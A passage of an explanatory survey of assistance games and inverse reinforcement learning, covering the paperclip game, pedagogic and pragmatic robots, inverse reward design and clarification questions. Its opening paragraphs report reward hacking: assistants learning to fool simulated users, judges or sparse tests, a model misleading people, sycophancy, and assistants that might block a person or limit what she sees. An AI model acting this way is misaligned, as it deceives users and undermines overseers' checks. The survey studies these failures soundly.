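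This removes the incentive to fool the simulated person, but the assistant can now gain by fooling the judge. If the judge marks a task as complete because the simulated person said "perfect, thanks", the assistant again has an incentive to fool that person. Hidden tests can fail in a similar way if there are too few of them. In the programming experiment by Wen and his co-authors, the training reward also came from tests, but only the two simplest for each problem. A correct program had to pass all the tests, 34 on average. The model learned to mislead people by exploiting this difference.

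An inaccurate simulation of the person does harm even if the judge is perfect. If the simulated person checks everything and finds every defect herself, the assistant gains nothing by pointing defects out. A real user who doesn't check would then be satisfied with faulty work, much as if the assistant had learned to please her.

The assistant's reward also has to include everything that the person achieves. In some experiments with a building assistant in Minecraft, Laidlaw and his co-authors rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that such an assistant might stop the person from acting so that it can do the work itself. Emmons and colleagues prove that, in games where neither player sees everything, even an assistant with exactly the right reward sometimes has reason to limit what the person sees.

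### The case for two stages

Two-stage learning is much easier to carry out. The reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and reinforcement learning then has a definite number to maximise. An assistant in an assistance game must instead solve a POMDP, and it needs a model of how people respond to its actions. Shah says that his paper described how an optimal assistant would behave and left aside how to build one. Laidlaw and his co-authors say that before the Minecraft work, researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals.

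A system that has already learned the goal can also start work sooner. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) compares an assistant with a system that learns a reward by IRL and then automates the task. When the person's actions and the machine's count equally, the automated system gains reward faster at first, because the assistant has to let the person act to learn from her. The paper's main measure is how much reward the person gets for her own effort, on the grounds that the machine's actions often use very few resources.

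The Minecraft study doesn't show whether assistance games work better than RLHF. Its assistant did much better than one trained to imitate an expert helper, but that kind of imitation corresponds to the stage of chatbot training before RLHF. Laidlaw and his co-authors did not test full RLHF because, in its usual form, raters compare single steps, and it is hard to say whether an assistant helps more by moving left or by moving up.

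Two-stage learning also lets developers examine the learned reward before any system acts on it. Shapira and colleagues did this by scoring responses that agreed with a mistake and responses that corrected it, and the scores predicted whether optimisation would make sycophancy better or worse. They also derived the smallest change to the reward that prevents sycophancy from increasing. In the example with the 60% preference, this change subtracts 0.41 from the reward of every response that agrees with the mistake. The rate of agreement then stays at 20%, however strong the training.

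Such a correction works only if developers know what to look for and can detect it reliably. Shapira and his co-authors did not test their correction in training, and they note that a model might learn to exploit the errors of whatever program detects agreement. Developers may miss subtler faults entirely, since a persuasive wrong answer can mislead them as it misled the evaluators.

Developers could examine the judge in an assistance game in the same way before training begins. But they could not check in advance what the assistant will conclude about a particular user's goal, because it reaches that conclusion only while helping her.

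## Teaching a goal by acting

If a person has not put her goal into words, her actions both get part of the task done and serve as the assistant's evidence of what she wants. In the kitchen, taking down the right tin does both, but in other tasks the most productive action is poor evidence of her goal.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues demonstrate this with a game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The person moves first and makes two items: two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The assistant sees what she made and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The game then ends, and the reward is the total value of everything they made.

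Suppose she acts as an expert would if no one were watching. She makes two of whichever item she values more, or one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2. The assistant's best response is IRL, which here means working out which values of θ would lead an expert to that choice and acting on their average. If she makes two staples, θ lies between 0 and 1/2 and averages 1/4. On average, 90 staples are then worth 67.5, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 22.5, so the assistant makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, if she makes two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. If she makes one of each, it concludes that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of each, because they are worth 50 and 90 of one kind would be worth only 45.

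A person who knows that the assistant responds in this way faces three options:

| She makes | Value of her items | The assistant makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 2(1 − θ) | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 2θ | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each is better than making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 (about 0.446). It is better than making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ < 51/92 (about 0.554). Between these two values she should make one of each, even though an expert would do so only at θ = 1/2.

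At θ = 0.49, for example, she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the assistant will make 90 more, worth 45.9, and if she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. So she does better by making one of each, which gives her 0.02 less from her own items but 4.1 more from the assistant's.

The assistant has no reason to change its behaviour in response. If a person who plays this way makes one of each, θ lies between the cut-offs and still averages 1/2, so making 50 of each is still the assistant's best choice. Its responses to two staples or two paperclips also remain its best choices, so the new pair of policies is an equilibrium.

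Under expert play, her two items are worth 1.5 on average and the assistant's are worth 67.5, for a total of 69. Teaching adds the difference between 51 and what the expert would have obtained, over the goals between the cut-offs:

$$2\int_{1/2}^{51/92} (51 - 92\theta)\, d\theta = \frac{25}{92} \approx 0.27$$

The total rises to about 69.27. The average gain is small because teaching changes her choice for only 11% of goals. For those goals, it adds 2.5 on average, or about 5%. An assistant that knew θ from the start would bring the total to 69.28, so teaching recovers nearly all of the loss caused by the assistant not knowing θ.

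### Expert demonstrations and optimal pairs

The game belongs to a class that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call apprenticeship games, in which the person can teach during a learning phase and the assistant then acts alone. They use it to prove that in some of these games, the person's best response to an assistant that runs IRL is not the expert demonstration that IRL assumes. If $\pi^E$ is the expert policy and br gives the best response to a policy, then

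$$\text{br}(\text{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E$$

In such a game, expert demonstration and IRL do not form an equilibrium. Since every optimal pair is an equilibrium, they are not an optimal pair. The theorem shows only that such games exist, and in the kitchen example expert demonstration does no harm.

The paper concludes that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly instead of ones that earn the most reward. In the paperclip game, wrongly assuming expert behaviour happens to be harmless. The IRL assistant sees one of each and wrongly concludes that θ is exactly 1/2, but it still does the right thing.

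To test the idea on a larger problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot moving around a grid. In the first half of each game, a simulated person steered the robot from the middle of the map. The robot then started from a random square and moved on its own. The reward on each square was a weighted sum of features. Each feature was strongest at one known point and weaker further away. The goal parameter θ was the list of weights, each a random number between −1 and 1.

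The robot always ran a standard algorithm, Maximum-Entropy IRL, and only the demonstrations differed. One simulated person collected as much reward as she could. The other chose her path τ with a rule that approximates the best response to the robot:

$$\tau^H = \arg\max_{\tau}\; \phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ adds up the features along the path, so the first term is the path's total reward. $\phi_\theta$ is the feature totals that the robot expects, on average, from someone with weights θ. The second term penalises a path whose totals differ from these, and η sets how much reward she will give up to make them match.

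On a map with two areas of high reward, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The teacher visited both areas, and the robot's estimate of the rewards was much closer to the truth.

The experiment compared the two demonstrators on 500 random goals, with either 3 or 10 features. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones. A second measure compared the inferred rewards with the true ones, and a third compared the behaviour that each would produce. The teacher did better on all three (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for each). Her advantage on the second and third measures was larger with 3 features than with 10, probably because fewer weights are easier to teach.

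A follow-up experiment varied how reliable the robot expected the person to be, and teaching worked best at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any path, while one that expects perfect behaviour cannot distinguish between the many goals that share the same best path.

### What people do when they have an audience

Both players in the grid experiment were programs, but Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, studied how people change their behaviour when they want someone to learn from it. For instance, a cook teaching a novice to prepare chicken might make a point of washing her hands where the novice can see. The paper's model treats a demonstration like a set of examples. The numbers 2, 18 and 202 are better examples for teaching "even numbers" than 2, 2 and 2 because they rule out more alternatives.

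In one experiment, 59 participants moved across a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while others earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Two of the goals had several equally short routes, some of which made the intended goal clear sooner. Over three attempts at each of these goals, participants who were showing a partner the goal took the clearer route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it.

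In a second experiment, with 58 participants, each tile colour (orange, purple or cyan) was either safe or took away two points, and the participants knew which. People who were showing wandered over several safe colours and often went back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times per round on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were only doing the task, but still won just as many points. When Ho and colleagues gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL algorithm, it recovered the tile values better from the paths of people who were showing, even though it assumed that they were only doing the task.

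These participants believed they were teaching another person once, before that person acted. *Help me help you* (Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) studied teaching during a shared task. Eighty pairs played 800 rounds of a game with ten coloured blocks in three rooms. One player had one of 48 secret goals, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C. The other could move a block or pass.

Moving a blue block into room C is consistent with six of the goals. Lifting a green block off a blue one may be just as useful, but it is consistent with twelve. The goal-holders' useful first moves tended to be consistent with fewer goals than useful moves picked at random (p = 0.002). The helpers passed on more than 40% of their first turns and less often later, as one would expect if they were waiting for evidence. But the study did not include people playing alone for comparison, so the goal-holders might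 have chosen clear first moves partly because they preferred to move blocks straight to where they belong.

### Players who model each other

If people choose actions for what those actions convey, an assistant can learn more by taking this into account. One way to describe such reasoning is as a ladder, in which each player has a model of the player on the rung below:

1. The literal person acts as if she were alone. She is usually Boltzmann-rational, so she favours the actions that achieve most by themselves.
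2. The literal assistant assumes that it is watching a literal person and updates its belief accordingly. This is ordinary IRL.
3. The pedagogic person predicts how the literal assistant will respond to each of her actions, and includes that response when she works out what the action is worth.
4. The pragmatic assistant assumes that it is watching a pedagogic person, and asks why she chose this action when others would have sent a different message.

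The ladder could continue with a person who models the pragmatic assistant, and so on. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, look for the point at which another rung would change nothing. Their solution joins two formulas:

$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)}$$

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

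The first is the Boltzmann formula for the person, who here sees the assistant's action before choosing her own. The second is Bayes' rule for the assistant's belief $b$. The person's choices depend on how the assistant will interpret them, because $Q$, the value of her action, includes how well the assistant will help once it holds the new belief $b'$. The assistant's interpretation in turn depends on how she chooses.

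The idea comes from cognitive models of human teaching, in which the teacher wants the learner to believe the right thing. The person in an assistance game instead wants her soup, so she teaches the assistant only as much as will help her get it.

The soup is one of two dishes in the paper's main example. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread, and salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Only the robot can purée and toast. The person wants soup, but the robot at first believes she wants salad. On her second turn she does nothing. A literal robot still believes she wants salad. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have chopped spinach if she had wanted salad, so it switches to soup.

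Fisac and colleagues also computed the chance of cooking the right dish out of four when the robot starts with no idea which one she wants:

| Reliability of the person's choices | Literal person and literal robot | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No errors | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1 the person makes so many mistakes that neither pair does much better than guessing. At β = 5 the pedagogic person and the pragmatic robot do better than a literal pair in which the person never errs. The simulated person behaves exactly as the robot's model predicts, so these numbers measure how much the players can gain when they understand each other perfectly.

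*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) applies a faster solution method to a similar cooking game. The person wants either a sandwich, made of bread and meat, or a tomato soup that also contains bread and meat. In the optimal pair of strategies, she signals soup by preparing tomatoes and a sandwich by doing nothing. Doing nothing makes no progress on the sandwich, but it is less likely to confuse the robot than preparing bread or meat, which both dishes need.

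The paper also describes a pilot study in which twelve people cooked with two virtual robots, one built to expect teaching and one built to expect a literal person. Participants did four tasks with each robot, with two, three, four and five possible recipes. Over all the tasks, the robot that expected teaching was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). It was significantly better with five recipes and no different with fewer. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it.

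The study is weak evidence for pragmatic robots. Each participant did the five-recipe task only once with each robot. Ten had a technical background, and the experimenters told the participants which robot was the "student" and which the "observer", which may have influenced their preferences. The participants' descriptions of their own behaviour are more informative. Many said they acted much the same with both robots, and one said they chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

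### The ceiling on literal inference

A literal assistant can be slow to learn, and worse, in some situations nothing the person does will get her what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, published in July 2026 by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac, shows this with the block-building task.

A person and a robot take turns building a shape out of four blocks, and after two turns they have a stack of two. One possible goal, the wide shape, needs both remaining blocks beside the stack. The other, the tall shape, needs one beside it and one on top, in either order. Each block in a right place earns a point, and each block in a wrong place loses a point. It is the person's turn, and the robot will add the last block.

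A literal person who wants the wide shape always puts her block beside the stack. If she wants the tall shape, both positions are equally good and she picks one at random. Let $b$ be the robot's belief that she wants the wide shape. After it sees her put a block beside the stack, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{b \cdot 1}{b \cdot 1 + (1-b)\cdot\frac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This formula assumes she never makes mistakes. If the robot allows for mistakes, it treats her move as weaker evidence and its belief rises less. The result is therefore the most a literal robot can infer from one move.

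If the person puts her block beside the stack, the robot will put its own there too only if its belief in the wide shape is then above 1/2. Setting 2b/(1 + b) equal to 1/2 gives b = 1/3, so the robot's starting belief must be above 1/3. Suppose it starts at 0.2 and the person wants the wide shape. If she puts her block beside the stack, the robot's belief rises only to 1/3, so it puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top, the robot is sure that she wants the tall shape and completes it by adding a block beside the stack. She gets the tall shape either way, though she has made no mistake and the robot has applied Bayes' rule correctly.

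The ceiling appears whenever every good action for her true goal is also good for a rival goal. If a literal person has $k$ equally good actions for her true goal θ and $m$ for a rival θ′, an action that is good for both can raise the assistant's belief in θ to at most

$$\frac{m\,b(\theta)}{m\,b(\theta) + k\,b(\theta')}$$

If the two goals have exactly the same good actions, then $m = k$ and the assistant learns nothing. The ceiling applies to a single action. If a similar choice came up several times, each block placed beside the stack would double the odds of the wide shape, and three would raise the assistant's belief in that shape from 0.2 to 0.67. The person in the example would run out of blocks before placing three there.

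A pedagogic person can break the tie between the two ways of building the tall shape. She expects the literal robot to choose its best option most of the time but to slip occasionally, with β = 1. If the robot's belief in the wide shape starts at 0.2, her options have these values:

| What she wants | Her block beside the stack | Her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

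When she wants the tall shape, her best move is now to put the block on top. A block beside the stack would leave the robot in some doubt, and it would then choose the wrong position 34% of the time, compared with 12% after a block on top. Each goal now has its own best move, so a pragmatic robot that sees a block beside the stack can conclude that she wants the wide shape. If the robot models her as making no mistakes, it can reach this conclusion unless it initially gave the wide shape zero probability.

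The argument depends on small differences in value. If the literal robot never slipped, it would complete the tall shape after either move, and a person who wanted that shape would again have no reason to prefer either move. The person also has to notice the difference. If the pragmatic robot models her choices with β = 1, a block beside the stack raises its belief only from 0.2 to 0.31, and it still builds the tall shape. With β = 5, the belief rises to 0.71.

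One round of this reasoning, up to the pragmatic assistant on the fourth rung, is enough to produce an optimal pair if the game meets two conditions:

- Every goal has its own best actions for the pedagogic person, with no overlap between goals.
- Signalling is free, so that after any of these actions the players can still earn as much as if the assistant had known the goal from the start.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls such a game action-separable. No pair of policies can earn more than the best pair would if the assistant already knew the goal. Under the two conditions, the pedagogic person and the pragmatic assistant earn that much, so no pair can do better.

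Many games don't meet these conditions. In the paperclip game, the person has only three actions for infinitely many values of θ, and at θ = 0.49 she gives up 0.02 of reward to signal. The game with the red and blue mugs fails for a different reason. A literal person picks a mug at random, so the literal assistant learns nothing from her choice, and the pedagogic person has no reason to prefer either mug. The ladder can strengthen a signal that already has some natural meaning, but it cannot establish a convention without one.

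The paper's experiment is a computation on the block task, without human participants. It varied the robot's starting belief and how reliable the robot assumed the person to be, then calculated the robot's belief after she put a block beside the stack. As the assumed reliability grew, the literal robot's belief levelled off at 2b/(1 + b), as predicted, while the pragmatic robot's belief passed 1/2 and approached certainty. The pragmatic robot approached certainty even from a starting belief of 0.01, where the literal robot can never get above 0.02.

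### When the person is not teaching

A pragmatic assistant infers more from each action, so it makes larger errors if the person wasn't trying to communicate anything. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk and must infer whether it may cross the grass. If the person doesn't mind the grass, a literal person chooses the grass or the pavement at random, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

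Suppose the robot starts at even odds on whether grass is allowed, then sees her take the pavement. A literal robot lowers its belief that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A pragmatic robot becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is wrong if grass is allowed and she was just walking home and happened to take the pavement.

The opposite mismatch, a pedagogic person with a literal assistant, does less harm. Milli and Dragan prove that this holds in every game where the players share a payoff. Write $H_0$ and $H_1$ for the literal and pedagogic person, $R_0$ and $R_1$ for the literal and pragmatic assistant, and $U$ for the payoff of a pair. Then

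$$U(H_1, R_1) \geq U(H_1, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_1)$$

Each inequality follows from a definition. The pragmatic assistant is the best response to the pedagogic person, so a literal assistant cannot do better with her. The pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal assistant as the literal person does, because that is the purpose of her teaching. The literal assistant is the best response to the literal person, so a pragmatic assistant cannot do better with that person.

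The block task illustrates the ranking. Suppose that 20% of people want the wide shape, that the robot knows this, and that nobody makes mistakes. The robot then completes the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 80% | 100% |
| Literal person | 80% | 60% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is what 80% of people want. The pragmatic robot builds the right shape for every pedagogic person. But half of the literal people who want the tall shape happen to put their block beside the stack, and the pragmatic robot builds the wide shape for them. In this example, the pragmatic robot does better on average than the literal one only if more than half of people are pedagogic.

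To see which case is closer to reality, Milli and Dragan tested a literal and a pragmatic assistant on the participants who had walked over coloured tiles for Ho and colleagues. Each assistant guessed which colours were safe. As the ranking predicts, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal assistant did with people who were teaching. But even with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic assistant did slightly worse than the literal one, though not significantly.

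The pragmatic assistant did better in simulations where the person followed the pedagogic model exactly, so its worse performance with real people had to come from how they depart from that model. Part of the explanation is that some would-be teachers behaved literally, and only 70.0% of them fit the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal assistant's hardly changed, but the pragmatic assistant was still ahead. Real teachers must therefore also differ from the model in other ways that hurt the pragmatic assistant more.

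A more accurate model of the person does not necessarily help the assistant infer the goal. A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teachers' moves far better than either alone, but an assistant that used the mixture was no better at guessing the safe colours.

Milli and Dragan give a small numerical example of how this can happen. In nine observations, three people have one goal and six have another, and a third of each group takes the same middle action. Under an accurate model of each group, that action is no evidence for either goal. Under a model that exaggerates how often the larger group takes it, the action makes that group's goal seem more likely, which is right in two of the three cases. The less accurate model assigns a higher probability to the true goals overall, 0.148 compared with 0.125, because its error happens to compensate for the observer's prior, which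 wrongly treats both goals as equally common.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of her is accurate. In the block task, people who want the wide shape can never get it from a literal robot that starts with a belief of 0.2. With a pragmatic robot that assumes careful choices, everyone has a move that gets them the shape they want. Someone who wanted the tall shape and got the wide one can put her block on top next time.

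The theorem and the reply can both be true. The theorem compares average results for people whose behaviour stays the same, while the reply concerns what a person could achieve if she knew how the robot interprets her actions. The average matters more for someone who uses a robot once and doesn't think about what it infers, so the literal robot is the safer choice for her, but the pragmatic robot's responsiveness is worth more to someone who uses it every day and can learn from its mistakes. Lazarski and Fisac did not test whether people learn this way.

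Whether the person teaches may matter more than which robot the designer chooses. Malik and colleagues simulated a cooking task with four recipes, using robots that held various right and wrong models of the person. Averaged over these robots, a person who taught got the right dish 94% of the time if she made no errors and 91% of the time if her choices were Boltzmann-rational. A person who acted as if she were alone got it 70% and 41% of the time, respectively. Milli and Dragan suggest that designers might do better to build robots that are easy to teach, and that simpler robots may be easier to teach because people can more easily predict what the robots will infer.

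## Instructions, questions and corrections as evidence

People convey goals in many ways besides demonstration, such as giving instructions, answering questions, choosing between two options, pushing a robot aside or reaching for its off switch. To learn from any of these, the assistant needs the term $P(o \mid \theta)$ in Bayes' rule, the probability that a person with goal $\theta$ would produce the observed behavior $o$. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a general method for defining this term.

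Their recipe treats whatever the person does as a choice. It needs a set $C$ of options that she could have chosen, and a "grounding" ψ that maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. She then chooses option $c$ with the Boltzmann probability

$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c);\,\theta)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c');\,\theta)}}$$

where $r(\psi(c);\theta)$ is the reward of that behaviour to a person with goal θ. She values an option only for the behaviour it stands for, whereas a pedagogic person would also consider what it teaches. Different kinds of evidence need different options and groundings:

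| What the person does | Options she chose from | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two routes | The two routes | The route she picks |
| Demonstrates a route | Every route she could have taken | The route she takes |
| Pushes the robot | Every possible push, including none | The robot's planned route, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | The robot staying where it is |
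| Gives an instruction | Every instruction she might have given | A random route among those that fit her words |
| Praises or scolds | Praise or scolding | What the robot did, if she praises it, or what she had expected, if she scolds it |

Even the state of a room can be evidence of what people want. If nobody has walked on a carpet that lies on the shortest path, people have probably been avoiding it.

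The robot can learn as much from the options she passed over as from the one she chose. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have told it to. The formula captures this because "stay there" would have a higher reward for that person.

### A comparison, a push and a switch-off

Suppose the assistant is bringing the person coffee in a dripping cup, and a rug lies between the kitchen and her desk. It doesn't know whether she minds drips on the rug. The possible outcomes are worth this much to her:

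| Route | If she minds | If she doesn't mind |
|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | −10 | 10 |
| Along its edge | 0 | 9 |
| Around it | 8 | 8 |
| Stopping before the rug, so no coffee | 0 | 0 |

With β = 0.1 and even odds at the start, the formula gives:

| What she does | Chance if she minds | Chance if she doesn't | New belief that she minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses "around" when asked to compare it with "across" | 86% | 45% | 66% |
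| Gives a big push that sends it around, when it was heading across and she could have given a small push or none | 62% | 30% | 67% |
| Switches it off when it was heading across | 73% | 27% | 73% |

Switching off is the strongest evidence because someone who didn't mind the drips would give up a coffee worth 10. If she does all three on different days, and her choices are independent given her goal, the assistant can multiply the probabilities, and its belief rises to 91%.

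These numbers depend on the assistant having the right list of the person's options. She could have pushed the assistant instead of switching it off. If the assistant adds the pushes to the list, its belief that she minds the rug is only 65% after the switch-off, because a person who minded could have pushed it onto a path around the rug and still had her coffee. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between kinds of feedback a "meta-choice" and propose using it as further evidence. They also warn that an assistant with the wrong list may learn the wrong reward.

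The formula can also help an assistant decide what kind of feedback to request. In simulations on small maps, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons were better later for settling the details.

### A written reward as evidence

Writing down a reward function is also a choice, so an assistant can treat the function as evidence of the person's goals instead of as its own final objective. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation gives a good reason to do so. It shows that, under general conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete description of what a person wants leads to arbitrarily large losses for her.

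*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a designer tests a reward in some environments and keeps it if the robot behaves well there. The written reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in situations like those tested, but poor evidence of what they want in others. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so her reward doesn't mention lava. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

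Let $\tilde\theta$ be the list of weights that Alice wrote for the terrain types, and θ the weights she would want if she had thought of everything. A robot that follows $\tilde\theta$ in the test environment covers so much dirt, so much grass and so on, and $\tilde\phi$ is the list of these totals, averaged over its possible paths. The robot's new belief is

$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, \theta^\top \tilde\phi}}{Z(\theta)}\, P(\theta)$$

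The numerator is large if the behaviour that Alice's reward produced in the tests scores highly under θ. The normalising term $Z(\theta)$ sums the same quantity over every reward she could have written. Without it, the rule would favour any θ that scores all behaviour highly.

The test environment contained no lava, so every possible written reward leads to a lava total of zero, and the lava weight in θ is multiplied by zero in both the numerator and $Z(\theta)$. If the robot's prior treats the weights as independent, its belief about lava is therefore the same after reading Alice's reward as before, even though she implicitly gave lava a weight of zero.

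Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. A shortcut crosses two such squares, and a detour takes four extra steps worth −1 each. Lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the robot plan for the worst reward among a sample from its belief. The shortcut's lava could then be worth −20, while the detour's extra steps total −4, so the robot takes the detour.

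Their simulated robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, and it also did better when the reward could be gamed. In that second test, two sensors had always given matching readings during design, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. Alice's reward could have relied on either sensor, so the cautious robot headed for a target that registered as one on both.

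In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava and had to work from 50 raw measurements of each square. It still avoided lava when the reward was a direct function of the measurements. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The robot considered only weighted sums of the measurements as possible rewards, and it was harder to find ones that matched the behaviour the classifier-based reward produced.

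Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, even valuable things such as a pot of gold. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lets the set of possible true rewards differ from the set of rewards the designer could have written. The 2017 experiments used random or preset rewards instead of human designers, so they don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes that the formula assumes.

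Further evidence can resolve ambiguities in a written reward. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that must move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. A written reward worked in two test settings, but many rewards consistent with it produced bad movements in two new ones. After one improved movement and one comparison were added as evidence, every reward still consistent with the evidence produced the right movement in all four settings.

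### Combining instructions with actions

Most instructions are incomplete, because speakers rely on the situation to fill the gaps. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that interprets a person's words together with her actions. In one task, a person and a robot move around a grid where coloured keys open doors to four gems, and the person asks for a red key when there are three red keys.

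The assistant assumes that the person has a plan for both of them. She carries out her own part and sometimes describes a few of the planned steps in words. A language model estimates how likely she would be to use these words for a given set of steps. The assistant then updates its belief about each goal $g$ and plan π:

$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{actions}, \text{words}) \propto P(g, \pi) \prod_t P(a^H_t \mid s_t, \pi)\; P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

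Here $a^H_t$ is her action at step $t$ and $u_t$ is what she says, if anything. For an invented example with three gems, suppose that the yellow and blue gems are behind different red doors and that the green gem needs no key. She has taken a few steps and then asked for "the red key":

| Her goal | Chance of her steps | Chance of her words | Product | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 86% |
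| Blue gem | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 14% |
| Green gem | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Her words alone leave the yellow and blue doors equally likely, and her steps alone leave the yellow and green doors equally likely. Together they make the yellow door the most likely, so the assistant fetches its key.

The product includes her actions but not the assistant's. The assistant chose its own actions without knowing her plan, so they aren't evidence of her goal. If it counted them, it might conclude from having stood still so far that her plan didn't require its help.

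CLIPS chooses the action that minimises the expected cost of reaching the person's goal, so it can help usefully even when that goal remains uncertain. For example, when the person asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it unlocks the one that leads to both gems she might want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested it on 30 problems in the grid and compared its inferences with those of 100 human raters, each of whom saw 15 of the problems:

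| | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was right | Time to reach the goal, relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 1.68 |
| Literal instruction-follower | – | 65% | 1.55 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 83% | – |

The assistant's beliefs about the goals also had a correlation of 0.93 with the raters' average judgements. In 25 problems in a simulated home, it gave the true goal a probability of 0.63 when it used both the person's words and her actions, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. In one problem, the person puts out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out that she needs three of each.

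The problems were small enough for CLIPS to check every possible goal, and it helped a simulated person who followed a joint plan, much as CLIPS assumed. CLIPS also never asks questions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave adding them to future work. Its planning method scores each action as if the goal would be known from the next step on, so an action gets no credit for revealing the goal.

Earlier conversations can also make a question unnecessary. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks an assistant to "normalize" a column of data, which could mean either of two standard calculations. If she has always meant the same one, the assistant shouldn't need to ask. The paper's benchmark tests whether language models can learn such habits from a user's past coding sessions and ask only when that history is not enough.

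### The decision to ask or act

A simple policy is to ask whenever a request is unclear. Darji and Lutellier (2025), in *Curiosity by Design*, trained a classifier to detect vague programming requests and a small language model to ask about them. The questions continue until the classifier rates the request as clear or the system reaches a limit. Human raters preferred its final answers to those of a system without this step in about 80% of cases. But an unclear request doesn't always justify a question, because the best response may be the same whatever the user meant, or she may find it easier to correct a wrong guess than to answer.

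Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, treat the decision as part of an assistance game. The goal parameter θ is the user's intent, written in ordinary language, and the shared reward is the quality of the result minus the cost to the user of reading, writing and dealing with wrong actions. Their method, REVOIR, fixes a model of the user and then repeats these steps:

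1. A language model proposes several intents that would explain the conversation so far, such as "she is asking about the 1947 film". It scores how well each fits, and REVOIR rescales the scores into a belief $b$.
2. The model drafts a response and estimates how good it would be under each intent. Averaging over the belief and subtracting costs gives $R(b)$, the immediate value of acting.
3. The model drafts several questions. For each question and each intent, it plays a user with that intent and answers. REVOIR updates the belief to $b'$ and works out how well it could then act.
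4. If the user can correct a wrong response, the model simulates her corrections in the same way.
5. REVOIR asks the best question if asking has a higher value than acting. Otherwise it acts.

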